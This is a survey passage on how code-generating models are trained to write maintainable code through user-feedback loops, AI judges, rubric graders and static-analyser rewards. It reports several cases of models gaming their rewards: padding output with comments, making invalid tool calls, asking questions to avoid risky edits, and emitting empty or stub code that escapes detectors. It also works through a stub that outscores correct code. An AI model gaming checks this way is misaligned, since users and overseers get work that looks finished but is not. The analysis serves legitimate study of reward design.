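GitHub trained its current completion model in three stages. Mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning, used curated modern code from nearly ten million repositories. SFT on synthetic examples then taught the model to fill gaps in code, because chat models often repeat the code before the cursor or overwrite the code after it. Finally, reinforcement learning rewarded suggestions that compile, follow the project's style, stay on the task and save the developer effort. GitHub describes acceptance and retention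 as tests for choosing which model to release, but doesn't say whether they were also part of the reward.

An early version of GitHub's reinforcement learning made completions too long and filled them with comments, which GitHub calls reward hacking. GitHub then added "comment guardrails" that penalise unnecessary comments, but it published no figures for comments before and after the change. A count of retained characters might not have exposed the problem, because leaving a harmless comment in is easier than deleting it. GitHub also had developers and language experts try models before release and give feedback on readability and taste, which is a more direct way to notice excessive length and commenting.

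With the new model, developers accepted and kept 20% more characters, and the acceptance rate rose by 12%. If they saw as many suggestions as before, each accepted suggestion left about 7% more text in the file on average. This could be because developers deleted less or because the suggestions were longer. The new model also had 35% lower latency, and a suggestion that appears sooner is more likely to be useful, whatever its style.

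### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

Cursor later applied its Tab method to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands. Agents usually train in simulated environments, which can reproduce a computer very realistically, but users are much harder to simulate accurately. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes training on the reactions of real users instead.

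In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of Composer, turns them into rewards, and updates all of the model's weights. Before release, it tests the new version, including on its own benchmark, CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The rewards are noisy even with fresh data, and the method needs large batches to make progress.

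Jackson and colleagues report these results from A/B tests on Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

The post gives no starting rates, sample sizes or margins of error. The changes are small. If they are relative and one message in ten was a complaint, complaints would fall from 100 to about 97 per thousand messages. This could still matter to a company with many users, and the gains might add up over repeated cycles. However, the wait also became shorter, which may have made some users less likely to complain.

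Two kinds of reward hacking appeared during training. Composer calls tools to do things such as read a file. At first, Cursor discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer could get a negative reward for failing a task but not for making an invalid call. Training therefore favoured invalid calls on tasks where Composer was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

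In the second kind, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could be penalized for a bad edit but not for code it had not written. Some questions are useful, but the reward never gave it a reason to stop asking, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the formula. In both cases, the model exploited an outcome with zero reward, which the Tab example uses to make a model hold back. A reward for small edits could fail in the same way, because a model could satisfy it by making no edits.

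Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to get away with when real people are using the model. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas users with work to do will object. The argument is good for faults that users notice, such as an agent that stops editing, but weaker for an unnecessary helper function or duplicated code, which may cause no trouble until someone has to change the code.

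Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. In the study of Cursor by He and colleagues, the extra warnings and complexity lasted longer than the extra speed, but most of the projects adopted Cursor too early for the study to show whether real-time training helps. An earlier version of the study, *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025), cites a finding that projects merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code, but leaves open whether such high acceptance leads to lasting quality.

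Cursor expects feedback to become rarer but more informative as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. It has also begun to use its records on a much larger scale. Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*, the announcement of a model that it trained with SpaceXAI, says that the training data included trillions of tokens of interactions between developers and agents. The announcement does not say whether users' reactions served as rewards. (Later sections cover Composer 2's length penalty and Cursor's use of written feedback on coding style in Composer 2.5.)

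### Evidence from JetBrains and Google

All these results come from companies describing their own products, and outsiders can't repeat the experiments without those companies' users. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* documents an open-source version of the accept-or-reject training loop, so another company with a code editor could try it. JetBrains and Google also tested their own products but published much more about their methods.

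JetBrains trained Mellum, a completion model with 4 billion parameters, and released versions of it openly. In *Mellum*, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) found that the base model tended to write past the end of the block it was completing. For supervised fine-tuning, they had the model fill realistic gaps, such as the body of a loop, and limited each missing piece to 700 characters. The average completion shrank from 16 lines to 7 or 8.

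After supervised fine-tuning, the model still tended to write verbose, hard-to-read code, so JetBrains trained it further with direct preference optimization (DPO). They sampled several completions of the same gap, had an LLM judge score them, and trained the model to prefer the better ones to the worse ones. They also split long examples into shorter pieces. The completions became shorter again, and the share that exactly matched the original developer's code rose from 30% to 43% on JetBrains' own benchmark. On the infilling version of HumanEval, which tests completions by running the code, the score fell slightly, from 55.9% to 53.8%.

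This is good evidence that training can teach a model to stop sooner, but not that learning from usage works. Pavlichenko and colleagues describe the DPO stage as using feedback from real-world scenarios, but the preference labels came from the judge. JetBrains used telemetry (automatic records of use) to evaluate a similar model in its products. For Python, developers accepted 34% of its suggestions, compared with 26% for a model 40 times smaller that runs on the user's own computer. For Go, they accepted a lower share of its suggestions (38%, compared with 42% for the smaller model), but the share of code written with completion was higher (46%, compared with 37%). Because the models differ so much in size, the comparison doesn't show how much the training methods contributed.

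Google's experiment was better controlled. In September 2025, Kini and colleagues randomly assigned 29,000 developers to either Gemini or a version adapted to Google's internal code, without telling them which. Over seven working days, the code that developers accepted from the adapted model was 16.8% more likely to survive into the final version of a submitted change. Google's reviewers look at maintainability as well as correctness, so this is better evidence of good code than survival for an hour.

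But the adapted model had also trained on about a trillion tokens of Google's internal data, and the experiment did not separate the effect of the usage logs from that of the other data. Developers reported that ordinary Gemini needed more attempts to get internal build rules and imports right. Much of the improvement may therefore come from better use of Google's libraries, not from cleaner code. Some developers in the Gemini group noticed the drop in quality and looked for ways around the experiment.

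Part of that internal data came from code review. Each example contains the code before review, a reviewer's comment and the edit that resolved it. If a reviewer writes "this loop could be a list comprehension" and the developer rewrites the loop, the example includes the reason for the change, which is missing from records of keystrokes and deletions. Kini and colleagues chose this data partly to teach design, complexity and maintainability, but they did not test its effect separately.

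## Can another AI model judge the code instead?

An AI judge can read every answer a model writes during training, and a team can tell it which qualities to look for. Human annotators are too slow to read every answer, and records of what users accept rarely include their reasons. Several teams have used AI judges to change how a model writes code. It is harder to show that the code got better, because teams sometimes measure the improvement with the same judge that supplied the training labels.

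### From sampled answers to a trained model

*From Code to Courtroom* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) lists three ways to use a judge: scoring a single answer, comparing two, or ranking several. A team can use the scores directly as rewards, or turn any of these judgments into preference pairs.

Weyssow, Kamanda and colleagues (2024), in *CodeUltraFeedback*, took the second route, in five steps:

1. They took 10,000 programming requests from a WizardCoder-style dataset and assigned 2,000 to each of five preferences: instruction following, explanation, complexity and efficiency, readability, and coding style.
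2. Four models, drawn at random from a pool of 14, answered each request. Each model's prompt included a principle related to the preference, which ChatGPT had written.
3. GPT-3.5 read the four answers together with a rubric for that preference, and gave each answer a score from 1 to 5 and a short reason.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became a preference pair, with ties broken at random.
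5. DPO trained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small assistant, on the pairs from 9,500 requests. The other 500 requests became a benchmark.

A team that wanted a reward model could train one on the same pairs and then use reinforcement learning.

Only some of the five preferences concern maintainability. "Complexity and efficiency", for example, refers to speed and resource use, not to how complicated the code is. The readability rubric is more relevant, but it mostly covers comments and documentation. Code with minimal comments gets a 2, and a 5 requires comments that are clear, concise and comprehensive.

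In one example, GPT-3.5 called a program clear but gave it a 2 because its comments lacked detail. Another program got a 5, largely for comments that explained every stage of the algorithm. That verdict was reasonable because the user had asked for an explanation of each stage, but the rubric stays the same when nobody has. The short even-numbers function from the first section has no comments, so it could easily score below the long one, and DPO would then make the long one more likely.

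### The gain depends on who measures it

Weyssow and colleagues tested the trained model on the 500 held-out requests. Two judges, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, scored the answers from 1 to 10. In the results below, both judges compared each answer with a reference answer by GPT-4.

| Model | Judged by GPT-3.5 | Judged by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B before training | 5.46 | 4.72 |
| After SFT | 5.83 | 5.84 |
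| After DPO | 6.79 | 5.08 |
| After SFT, then DPO | 7.08 | 5.85 |
| WizardCoder 33B, for comparison | 6.26 | 6.75 |

Adding DPO after SFT raised the score by 1.25 points when GPT-3.5 was the judge and by 0.01 when GPT-4 was. Each judge's scores rose most after the training that used its own output. GPT-3.5 had labelled the DPO pairs. GPT-4 had written the example answers for SFT, and the scores it gave rose much more from SFT than from DPO.

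This could be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the model had learned each judge's preferences. Whether the small trained model beats WizardCoder, which is nearly five times its size, also depends on the judge. The choice of reference answer mattered less. When GPT-3.5 compared answers with GPT-4's references instead of its own, scores fell by 0.3 to 0.8 points, but the order of the models barely changed.

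GPT-3.5 might have been the better judge. Two of the researchers rated 100 answers themselves, and their readability ratings were much closer to GPT-3.5's than to GPT-4's. However, they followed the same judging set-up as the models, including its emphasis on comments. Their agreement with GPT-3.5 suggests that it applied the rubric as they would have, but doesn't show that the rubric measures how easily someone could change the code.

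### Length, comments and self-preference

A judge model can favor heavily commented code because the rubric rewards comments, as it did here, or because of the model's own bias. Nine language models discussed in an earlier section gave their highest readability scores to the two most heavily documented classes. A rubric could tell the judge to ignore comments that only restate the code, but someone would then have to check that it did.

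Length bias looks mild in this dataset. The answers that GPT-3.5 scored highest tended to be only slightly longer than those it scored lowest, and Weyssow and colleagues think the wide range of lengths in both groups helps prevent a bias towards verbosity. But a small length gap in the labels can grow during training, as it did with NVIDIA's annotators. Kadam's length-corrected scores are one remedy, but they have been used to measure code, not to train a model.

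Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-3.5 was one of the 14 models that answered the requests, so it sometimes scored its own work. It gave its own answers an average of 3.69 out of 5, which was higher than its average for any of the 12 open models but lower than the 3.98 it gave GPT-4.

The two judges' scores on the benchmark don't show a clear bias either. GPT-3.5 scored its own answers 0.92 points above WizardCoder's, while GPT-4 scored them only 0.60 above. But GPT-3.5 scored its answers 1.60 points above those of the 13-billion-parameter CodeLlama, and GPT-4 scored them 2.52 above. If GPT-3.5 favoured itself, the effect was too small or too uneven to show in these averages. The effect of GPT-3.5's labels on the trained model is a more serious concern.

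Judges can also miss real differences. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) built 219 pairs of reasoning chains about programming problems, and people checked that one chain in each pair was sound and the other flawed. GPT-3.5 picked the sound one 50.7% of the time, which is no better than guessing. GPT-4-Turbo picked it 63.7% of the time and DeepSeek-V3 66.9%.

Fan and colleagues trained a reward model on pairs whose differences they created deliberately. They asked a language model to improve a piece of reasoning, or to damage it by adding a factual error or a gap in the logic. The instruction determined which version was labeled better, so no judge had to compare them. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on such pairs chose correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with 50.3% before. A team could make pairs for code style in the same way, for example by asking a model to add a needless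 helper to a clean function.

A reward model that ranks answers well can still fail when another model is trained to maximize its scores. When Fan and colleagues simply added their reasoning reward to the test reward, the model's reasoning scores rose, but it didn't write more correct code. They therefore put the reasoning reward behind a correctness gate, which the next section covers.

### Does style improve more reliably than correctness?

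Weyssow and colleagues trained a single model. In *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, Sivapiran and Uddin (2026) trained five, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, Qwen2.5-Coder, CodeLlama and two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder. They trained the base and instruction-tuned versions of each model separately, using SFT and then one of two preference methods.

The two methods were DPO and BoNBoN, which is meant to make a single answer from the model about as good as one chosen by best-of-n sampling. It combines SFT on the best sampled answer with a preference loss that contrasts the best answer with the worst.

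Sivapiran and Uddin conclude that scores on the five CodeUltraFeedback preferences, which they call "non-functional", improved more reliably than scores on correctness and speed, which they call "functional". For models that were already instruction-tuned, they report average gains of 10.6% on non-functional tasks and 4.9% on functional ones.

The researchers labelled the training pairs by running the code, not by using an AI judge. Each model wrote several answers to a request, and a passing answer became the preferred one and a failing answer the rejected one. For the non-functional data, they changed the prompts to ask for a quality such as readability, but they describe choosing the pairs in the same way. Pairs chosen this way identify which answer worked, not which was easier to read, so any improvement in style had to come from the changed prompts or as a side effect of preferring working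 code.

The AI judge came in only at the end, when GPT-3.5 scored the trained models on CODAL. These are the average scores out of 10 for the instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Before | After DPO | After BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8B | 5.42 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 7B | 6.19 | 6.20 | 6.22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3B | 3.35 | 3.32 | 3.33 |
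| CodeLlama, 7B | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.37 |

Only Llama 3 clearly improved. Its readability score rose from 6.03 to 6.45 with DPO, and its score for complexity and efficiency rose from 5.21 to 6.85. Three models hardly changed, and CodeLlama got worse.

The reported 10.6% is hard to reconcile with this table, where the average relative change in scores after DPO is a fall of about 1.4%. Averaging only the increases among the separate scores for the five preferences gives about 11%, so the published figure may leave out the scores that fell. The functional results are also reported inconsistently. According to the summary, 51% of them improved, but a count elsewhere in the paper has 15.8% improving, 36.8% staying flat and 47.4% getting worse.

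CodeLlama's results also look suspicious. Weyssow and colleagues had GPT-3.5 judge the same instruction-tuned model on the benchmark that CODAL comes from, and the model scored at least 5.46 before any further training. A score of 0.60 suggests a technical fault, such as a badly formatted prompt, although Sivapiran and Uddin attribute the poor results to the model being incompatible with the training methods.

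The most striking percentages come from the base models, which started near zero. BoNBoN raised CodeLlama's non-functional score by 75%, from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10. DPO lowered the same model's functional score on HumanEval by 40%, from 3.0% to 1.8%, or from about five solved problems to three out of 164. Neither change is much evidence of how an assistant would behave.

The study is useful for its range of models and shows that a training recipe that helps one model may do nothing for another. It provides little support for the general claim that style responds to training more reliably than correctness.

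### A reward model with separate criteria

If a judge gives a single score, a team can't tell whether an answer won because it was easier to maintain or because it ran faster. *Themis* (Paul, Gurevych and Glavaš, 2026) trained reward models that take the criterion as part of the prompt, so the same model can give one program a separate score for each of five criteria: correctness, speed, memory use, security, and readability and maintainability together.

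Many training pairs come from programmers' changes on GitHub, as in OctoPack. Here the file before the change becomes the rejected answer, and the file after it becomes the preferred one. Paul and colleagues used search terms and small classifiers to find changes that improved one of the five qualities. For the benchmark, they also had several language models discard changes with mixed or unclear purposes. A model then wrote a request that the code could have answered. The training set, which also includes data from programming contests and synthetic bugs, has more than 350,000 pairs in eight programming languages.

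The loss has three parts, which amount to:

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_w)-r(y_l)\big) \;-\; \lambda\log p_\theta(y_w\mid x) \;+\; \mu\,\big(r(y_w)+r(y_l)\big)^2$$

The first part is the Bradley–Terry loss from the first section. The second trains the reward model to predict the text of the preferred answer as well as to score it, which helps prevent overfitting. The third keeps the scores near zero. The Bradley–Terry loss is the same for scores of 1.2 and 0.2 as for scores of 101.2 and 100.2, but the square of their sum is 1.96 for the first pair and about 40,600 for the second. The constants $\lambda$ and $\mu$ weight the second and third parts.

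Paul and colleagues tested the models on about 8,900 pairs of programs. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, picked the better program 91.8% of the time overall and 87.6% of the time on readability and maintainability. The best existing reward model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, reached 75.5% on readability. Judges that write out their scores as text often did far worse. One with 14 billion parameters got 25% on readability, probably because it often gave both programs the same score and ties counted as errors.

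They also trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter model on different data, with these results for readability and maintainability:

| Training data | Better program chosen |
|---|---|
| All five criteria, usually named in the prompt | 86.1% |
| All five criteria, never named | 82.1% |
| Readability and maintainability pairs only | 71.1% |
| Correctness pairs only | 62.3% |

Naming the criterion improved the model's judgments by four points. The model also judged readability much better when it had learned from pairs about speed, memory, security and correctness as well. Paul and colleagues take this as a sign that learning to judge one criterion helps with the others, though the model trained on all the criteria also had more pairs to learn from.

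An important weakness of the readability figures is that 1,371 of the 1,499 test pairs come from the same kind of GitHub search as the training data. The test changes are from other repositories and later years, so the model can't have memorised them. But both sets count a change as an improvement if its author and several language models classified it as a clean-up. A reward model could therefore score well by recognising typical clean-ups and still rank two new programs with different designs wrongly.

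A second test used pairs of correct and incorrect programs that had been altered to fool a judge. The 32-billion-parameter model chose correctly 81% to 83% of the time and the 8-billion-parameter model 72% to 75%, so the larger model was harder to fool. These pairs tested correctness, and a program altered to look maintainable might be harder to catch. Paul and colleagues tested the reward models by having them rank existing code. Training a code model to raise the readability score would be a harder test, because the model could search for weaknesses over thousands of updates.

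### Rubrics in the training of coding agents

Companies that train coding agents have begun to grade code quality as well as test results. *Introducing SWE-1.5* (Teo, Jha and colleagues, 2025) reports that when tests provide the only reward, models write overly verbose code and wrap too much of it in error handling. The AI company Cognition therefore combined three kinds of grader for its SWE-1.5 model: ordinary tests, rubrics for the quality of the code and the approach, and an agent that tries out the finished product in a browser.

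Cognition asks human experts to try to get good grades without doing the work properly, then repairs the weaknesses they find in the graders before the model can exploit them. Teo and colleagues call this reward hardening. They report that several rounds exposed many gaps in the tests and made bad solutions much less likely to pass. They give no comparable result for the rubrics. Cognition trained SWE-1.5 on these tasks at a relatively small scale and expected stronger effects on quality in later models. The announcement includes no measurement of code quality.

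Good rubrics take a lot of work. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* calls rubric grading subjective and describes how the company tries to control this with adversarial tests, calibration and several stages of review. Open-source maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task in the benchmark. At 40 hours each, the 16,000 prompts used to train Turing LLM's code specialist would take 640,000 hours, or roughly 320 years of full-time work. Much of the maintainers' time presumably went into building the tasks rather than the rubrics, but few teams could prepare a large training set this way.

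An agent can write the rubric instead. In *Agentic Rubrics* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an agent explored a repository and wrote a checklist for a particular request. A judge then scored proposed patches against the checklist without running them. When one patch passed the project's tests and another failed, the passing patch scored higher about 89% of the time. The checklist also revealed faults that the tests had missed. Because the agent reads the repository first, its checklist can include local conventions that a general rubric would omit. However, the 89% measures agreement with tests, so it doesn't show that higher-scoring patches are more maintainable.

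Cosine, another maker of coding agents, penalizes specific faults instead of using a general quality score. It lowers the reward when the agent writes needless branching or deep nesting, duplicates an existing function, leaves unused code, or departs from the surrounding project's conventions. These penalties apply even if the agent completes its task. Separate penalties make it easier to see which fault the model is learning to avoid. Most of these faults are also well defined, so a program can detect some of them without an AI judge.

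Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a reward for correctness, succinctness and good engineering practice, with additional rewards for coding style and communication. It doesn't specify whether an AI judge, a fixed rule or something else scores the style. During training, the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments. Cursor watches for such behavior and adds new rewards when needed.

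Cursor also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so that tiny differences in style don't become large advantages when every answer is correct. If two answers earn 1.50 and two earn 1.46, their advantages without the division are +0.02 and −0.02 instead of +1 and −1. So a judge's small and possibly random preferences have much less influence, while a failed test still counts heavily.

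### Feedback on a single step

A reward for the whole task gives little information about where the agent went wrong. An agent may produce hundreds of thousands of tokens and make hundreds of tool calls, and one awkward loop in its code will hardly affect the final score. Even if the loop lowers the score, the model needs many other attempts to learn that the loop was the cause.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a way to correct one step at a time. Suppose that, in the middle of a long task, the agent writes a loop over `range(len(numbers))` when it could loop over the numbers directly. The training system inserts a short hint just before that step, such as "Reminder: loop over items directly where possible". (In Cursor's own example, the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, and the hint lists the available tools.) The model with the hint acts as the teacher, and the same model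 without the hint is the student. Training moves the student's token probabilities towards the teacher's for that step only.

In the usual form of this method, the loss is the KL divergence between the two:

$$L_{\text{hint}} = D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s,\text{hint})\big)$$

Here $s$ is everything the agent has seen so far, and training changes only the student. If the student gives the index loop a probability of 0.6 and the direct loop 0.4, while the teacher gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the loss is 0.75. If training moves the student to 0.2 and 0.8, the loss falls to 0.04. The student learns to write the direct loop without a reminder. The ordinary reward for the whole task still applies.

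The hint states the fault, as a code review comment does, so the model doesn't have to infer it from a score. This also leaves less room for a judge's general bias toward long answers to affect training. But someone or something still has to decide which step was faulty and what the hint should say, and a bad hint would teach a bad habit just as efficiently. The method also depends on the model already being able to do better when given a hint.

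The method should suit local faults such as a redundant comment or an awkward loop. It is less clear how it would handle a poor design that emerges over fifty reasonable-looking edits, where no single edit is the obvious place for a hint. Cursor says it applied the method to coding style and communication in Composer 2.5, but gives no figures for its effect on either.

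## Can code-checking tools supply the reward?

A static analyser scores code more predictably than a language model does. It gives a program the same score every time, ignores any explanation around the code, and usually takes less than a second. Models trained on an analyser's findings learn to write code that produces fewer of them, and in one experiment people preferred the resulting code. But an analyser often reports no problems in a program that does nothing useful, so the reward must also depend on whether the code works.

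### Turning findings into a number

A code analyser produces a list of findings, such as an unused import on line 1, but reinforcement learning needs a single number. *Improving LLM-Generated Code Quality with GRPO* (Robeyns and Aitchison, 2025) introduces a Python library that converts the findings into a number. The library runs existing tools, including Pylint, Radon for complexity, Vulture for dead code and Bandit for security, and adds its own checks for faults such as infinite loops. It follows an industry standard that covers security, reliability and performance as well as maintainability.

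The library gives each finding a severity, and each severity has a weight: 0.5 for information only, 1 for low, 2.5 for medium, 5 for high and 10 for critical. If $N_s$ is the number of findings of severity $s$ and $w_s$ is the weight, the quality score is

$$r_{\text{quality}} = \frac{1}{1+W}, \qquad W = \sum_s w_s N_s$$

A program with no findings scores 1. One low finding reduces the score to 0.5, and one medium finding reduces it to 0.29. The score falls steeply at first and then flattens, so fixing the only medium finding in a program raises its score by 0.71, but fixing one of eight raises it by only 0.006. The formula therefore rewards a spotless program much more than it rewards improvements to a messy one.

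The formula also counts findings without dividing by the length of the program, which tends to favor short programs because they have fewer places for problems. Pylint's own score divides by the number of statements, so a model could raise it by padding the code. Issues per thousand lines has the same weakness. A plain count suits a team that wants concise code, as long as something else stops the model from leaving out parts of the task.

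In this case the something else is a test score. The total reward is

$$r = 0.2\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{correct}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{quality}}$$

The model earns the format score by putting its answer in one well-formed code block, and the correctness score is the share of tests the program passes.

### How a broken program can win

Here is another answer to the even-numbers request from the first section:

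```python
def evens(numbers: list[int]) -> list[int]:
    """Return the even numbers in a list."""
    return numbers
```

This stub has the outline of a function but doesn't do the job. It has type annotations, a description and no branches, so suppose the library reports no problems. If every test list contains an odd number, the stub fails every test. Its reward is then 0.2 + 0 + 0.5 = 0.70.

A function that passes every test but has one medium-severity finding gets 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.29 = 0.64, less than the stub's 0.7. If GRPO compared only these two answers, the stub would have an advantage of +1 and the working function −1, so training would make the stub more likely. To beat the stub, a correct program needs a quality score above 0.4, which allows one low-severity finding but not two.

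A correctness gate, which pays the quality score only if the program passes all its tests, fixes this:

| Program | Tests passed | Quality | Reward without gate | Reward with gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stub, no findings | 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Nearly right, no findings | 90% | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Correct, one medium finding | 100% | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Correct, no findings | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

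A softer gate would multiply the quality score by the share of tests passed. The stub would again drop to 0.20, but the nearly right program would get 0.92 and still outscore the correct program that has a finding, which few teams would want. The strict gate also has a drawback, because a model gets no feedback on quality from answers that fail a test. A weak model that solves three problems in ten would get none from 70% of its answers.

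In their survey of reward design, Masud and colleagues advise against weighted sums that let a good score on a secondary measure make up for failed tests. They recommend making the secondary reward conditional on correctness. One of their examples is Fan and colleagues' gated reasoning reward, which can distinguish better solutions from good ones but cannot compensate for a bad one. Fixed weighted sums are still common in the work they survey.

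### Results with three small models

Robeyns and Aitchison did not use a gate, so their experiment shows what a plain sum does in practice. They found the usual benchmarks too simple to reveal differences in quality, so they had the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro write 200 new problems. Each problem contains a poor program to improve. One adds up the priorities of some tasks, but also opens a log file that it never closes and scrambles the category names with a hash function for no reason.

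They trained three small models with GRPO, with and without the quality reward, and tested them on problems held back from training:

| Model | Quality without | Quality with | Correctness without | Correctness with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 3B | 0.766 | 0.878 | 0.567 | 0.690 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 0.859 | 0.894 | 0.601 | 0.609 |
| OLMo 2, 1B | 0.791 | 0.864 | 0.305 | 0.217 |

Quality scores rose for all three models. Correctness also rose for Qwen and barely changed for Llama, but fell by more than a quarter for OLMo. The paper's conclusion that correctness did not decline does not hold for OLMo.

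Under the reward formula, OLMo gained more from higher quality than it lost from lower correctness. The higher quality score added 0.5 × 0.073 = 0.037 to its average reward, while the drop in correctness subtracted only 0.3 × 0.088 = 0.026. This is a milder version of the trade-off that favours the stub. It doesn't prove that OLMo learned to write stubs, since such a small model might have got worse for other reasons. Repeating the run with a gate would help settle this.

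To check for reward hacking, Robeyns and Aitchison showed people unlabelled pairs of solutions from the two Qwen models, in random order, and asked them to pick the one of higher quality. People chose the quality-trained model's code in 78.6% of 159 comparisons (95% confidence interval 72% to 84%). Few studies of analyser rewards include any human judgement, so this is valuable evidence that the higher scores reflected better code. But the quality-trained model also wrote correct code more often, which may explain some of the preference. Robeyns and Aitchison made no such comparison for OLMo, where reward hacking is a more obvious possibility.

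The paper's introduction also says that the quality-trained model wrote shorter code on average, but the paper gives no lengths. The quality-trained version is shorter in three of the four pairs of programs the paper prints. In the fourth, a function that multiplies a list of numbers grew from 14 lines to 18, not counting comments. The longer version checks that its input is a list and imports a module it never uses. One of the shorter programs computes a hash of its data but never uses it, although the library has checks for unused variables and for that type of hash. A reward that counts findings could plausibly shorten code, but four examples are not enough to show that it did.

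### Type checking as a stand-in for maintainability

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a larger set of experiments in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*. They used their method, REAL, to train Qwen2.5-Coder models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

REAL has one detector for security and another for maintainability. The security detector traces how data moves through a program. For example, it flags a database query if text typed by a user can reach the database without first being made safe. Yao and colleagues designed it to miss as few faults as possible, even if that means more false alarms.

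For maintainability, the paper uses MyPy, which checks Python's optional type annotations. These annotations state what kind of value a function takes and returns. In the paper's example, a temperature converter declares the temperature to be text and then does arithmetic with it. MyPy reports the mismatch and the missing return type.

Annotations help readers and catch some bugs, but they are a small part of maintainability. With annotations added, the long even-numbers function from the first section would pass MyPy despite its three comments and pointless `else: pass`, while the one-line version without annotations would fail. A model could also satisfy MyPy by labeling every value `Any`, which gives the reader no information about the types.

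The quality score is 1 if the detector finds nothing and 0 otherwise. REAL combines it with the share of tests passed:

$$r = \alpha\,r_{\text{quality}} + (1-\alpha)\,r_{\text{tests}}$$

Code that doesn't run gets −1. If tests and quality are weighted equally, a clean stub that fails every test gets 0.5, and so does a program that passes every test but lacks one annotation. REAL therefore has no correctness gate either, but a model can get more than 0.5 only if its code passes some tests and earns some credit for quality.

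Yao and colleagues tested maintainability on 519 problems adapted from APPS. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Training | Passes tests | Passes MyPy | Passes both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.0% | 15.8% | 10.8% |
| None, but prompted for maintainable code | 56.5% | 23.1% | 16.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 52.6% | 86.9% | 46.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, tests only | 66.7% | 15.0% | 12.1% |
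| Reinforcement learning, MyPy only | 56.5% | 94.4% | 54.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, both | 66.7% | 92.3% | 62.0% |

The combined reward greatly improved MyPy results, and the code was no less correct than with training on tests alone. Training on tests alone barely changed the MyPy results, as one would expect if tests contain no information about type annotations.

A quality that the reward ignores can also get much worse. On a set of database tasks, training the same model on tests alone raised the share of working programs from 65% to 87%, but the share that passed the security detector fell from 88% to 6%. With the combined reward, 86% of programs worked and all of them passed the detector.

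The maintainability gain looks less dramatic given the low starting point. Only 15.8% of programs passed MyPy before training, probably because the model seldom wrote complete annotations. Adding them is easy to learn, and supervised fine-tuning on annotated solutions had already raised the figure to 87%. Yao and colleagues also measured quality with the same detectors that supplied the reward, and did not ask people to compare the programs. Their results show that a model can learn to satisfy a type checker without writing less correct code, but not that the code became easier to change.

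### When quality is the only reward

In an early experiment with a security dataset, Yao and colleagues trained a model on the quality score alone. It learned to produce empty code or only comments, which gave the detector nothing to flag. This is the clearest case of reward hacking in the work on analyser rewards, and it led Yao and colleagues to add tests.

Their later experiments suggest that the danger depends on the model. When they trained the smallest model on MyPy alone, 99.8% of its programs passed MyPy, but the share that passed their tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. For the largest model, that share fell by only 2.5 percentage points. A stronger model may be able to add type annotations to a working program easily, and so get little extra reward from programs that don't do the task, but nobody has tested this explanation.

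Four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, including the same Qwen2.5-Coder model, could also still solve programming problems after training without tests in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026). The only reward was Pylint's score, given whenever the code was valid Python. After training, all four models solved more of MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems. On HumanEval, three improved and Qwen2.5-Coder fell from 88.4% to 85.4%, a difference of five problems, which could be chance. Pylint's score does reflect correctness a little, because Pylint reports some real bugs, such as undefined names.

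The study's main argument for Pylint is that it takes little compute, whereas running tests roughly doubled the training time for two of the models. But Ouyang and colleagues measured only whether the code worked, so even this study, in which an analyser supplied the whole reward, doesn't show whether the code became more maintainable.

### Penalising the tokens at fault

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a program works but imports a module it never uses, the penalty for that import lowers the advantage of every other line too. The analyser identifies the line at fault, but this information is lost when its findings are combined into one number.

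Aghadavoodi Jolfaei, Maninger and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards*, run Ruff, a Python linter, on the finished program and attach each penalty to the tokens that caused the finding. In the example above, the penalty would go to the import line, though their algorithm, PPO, also passes part of it back to earlier tokens. A failed test doesn't show which line is at fault, so they spread the test reward evenly over the code. Tests have a weight of 0.7, and the linter, a syntax check and a comparison with the reference solution's data flow have 0.1 each.

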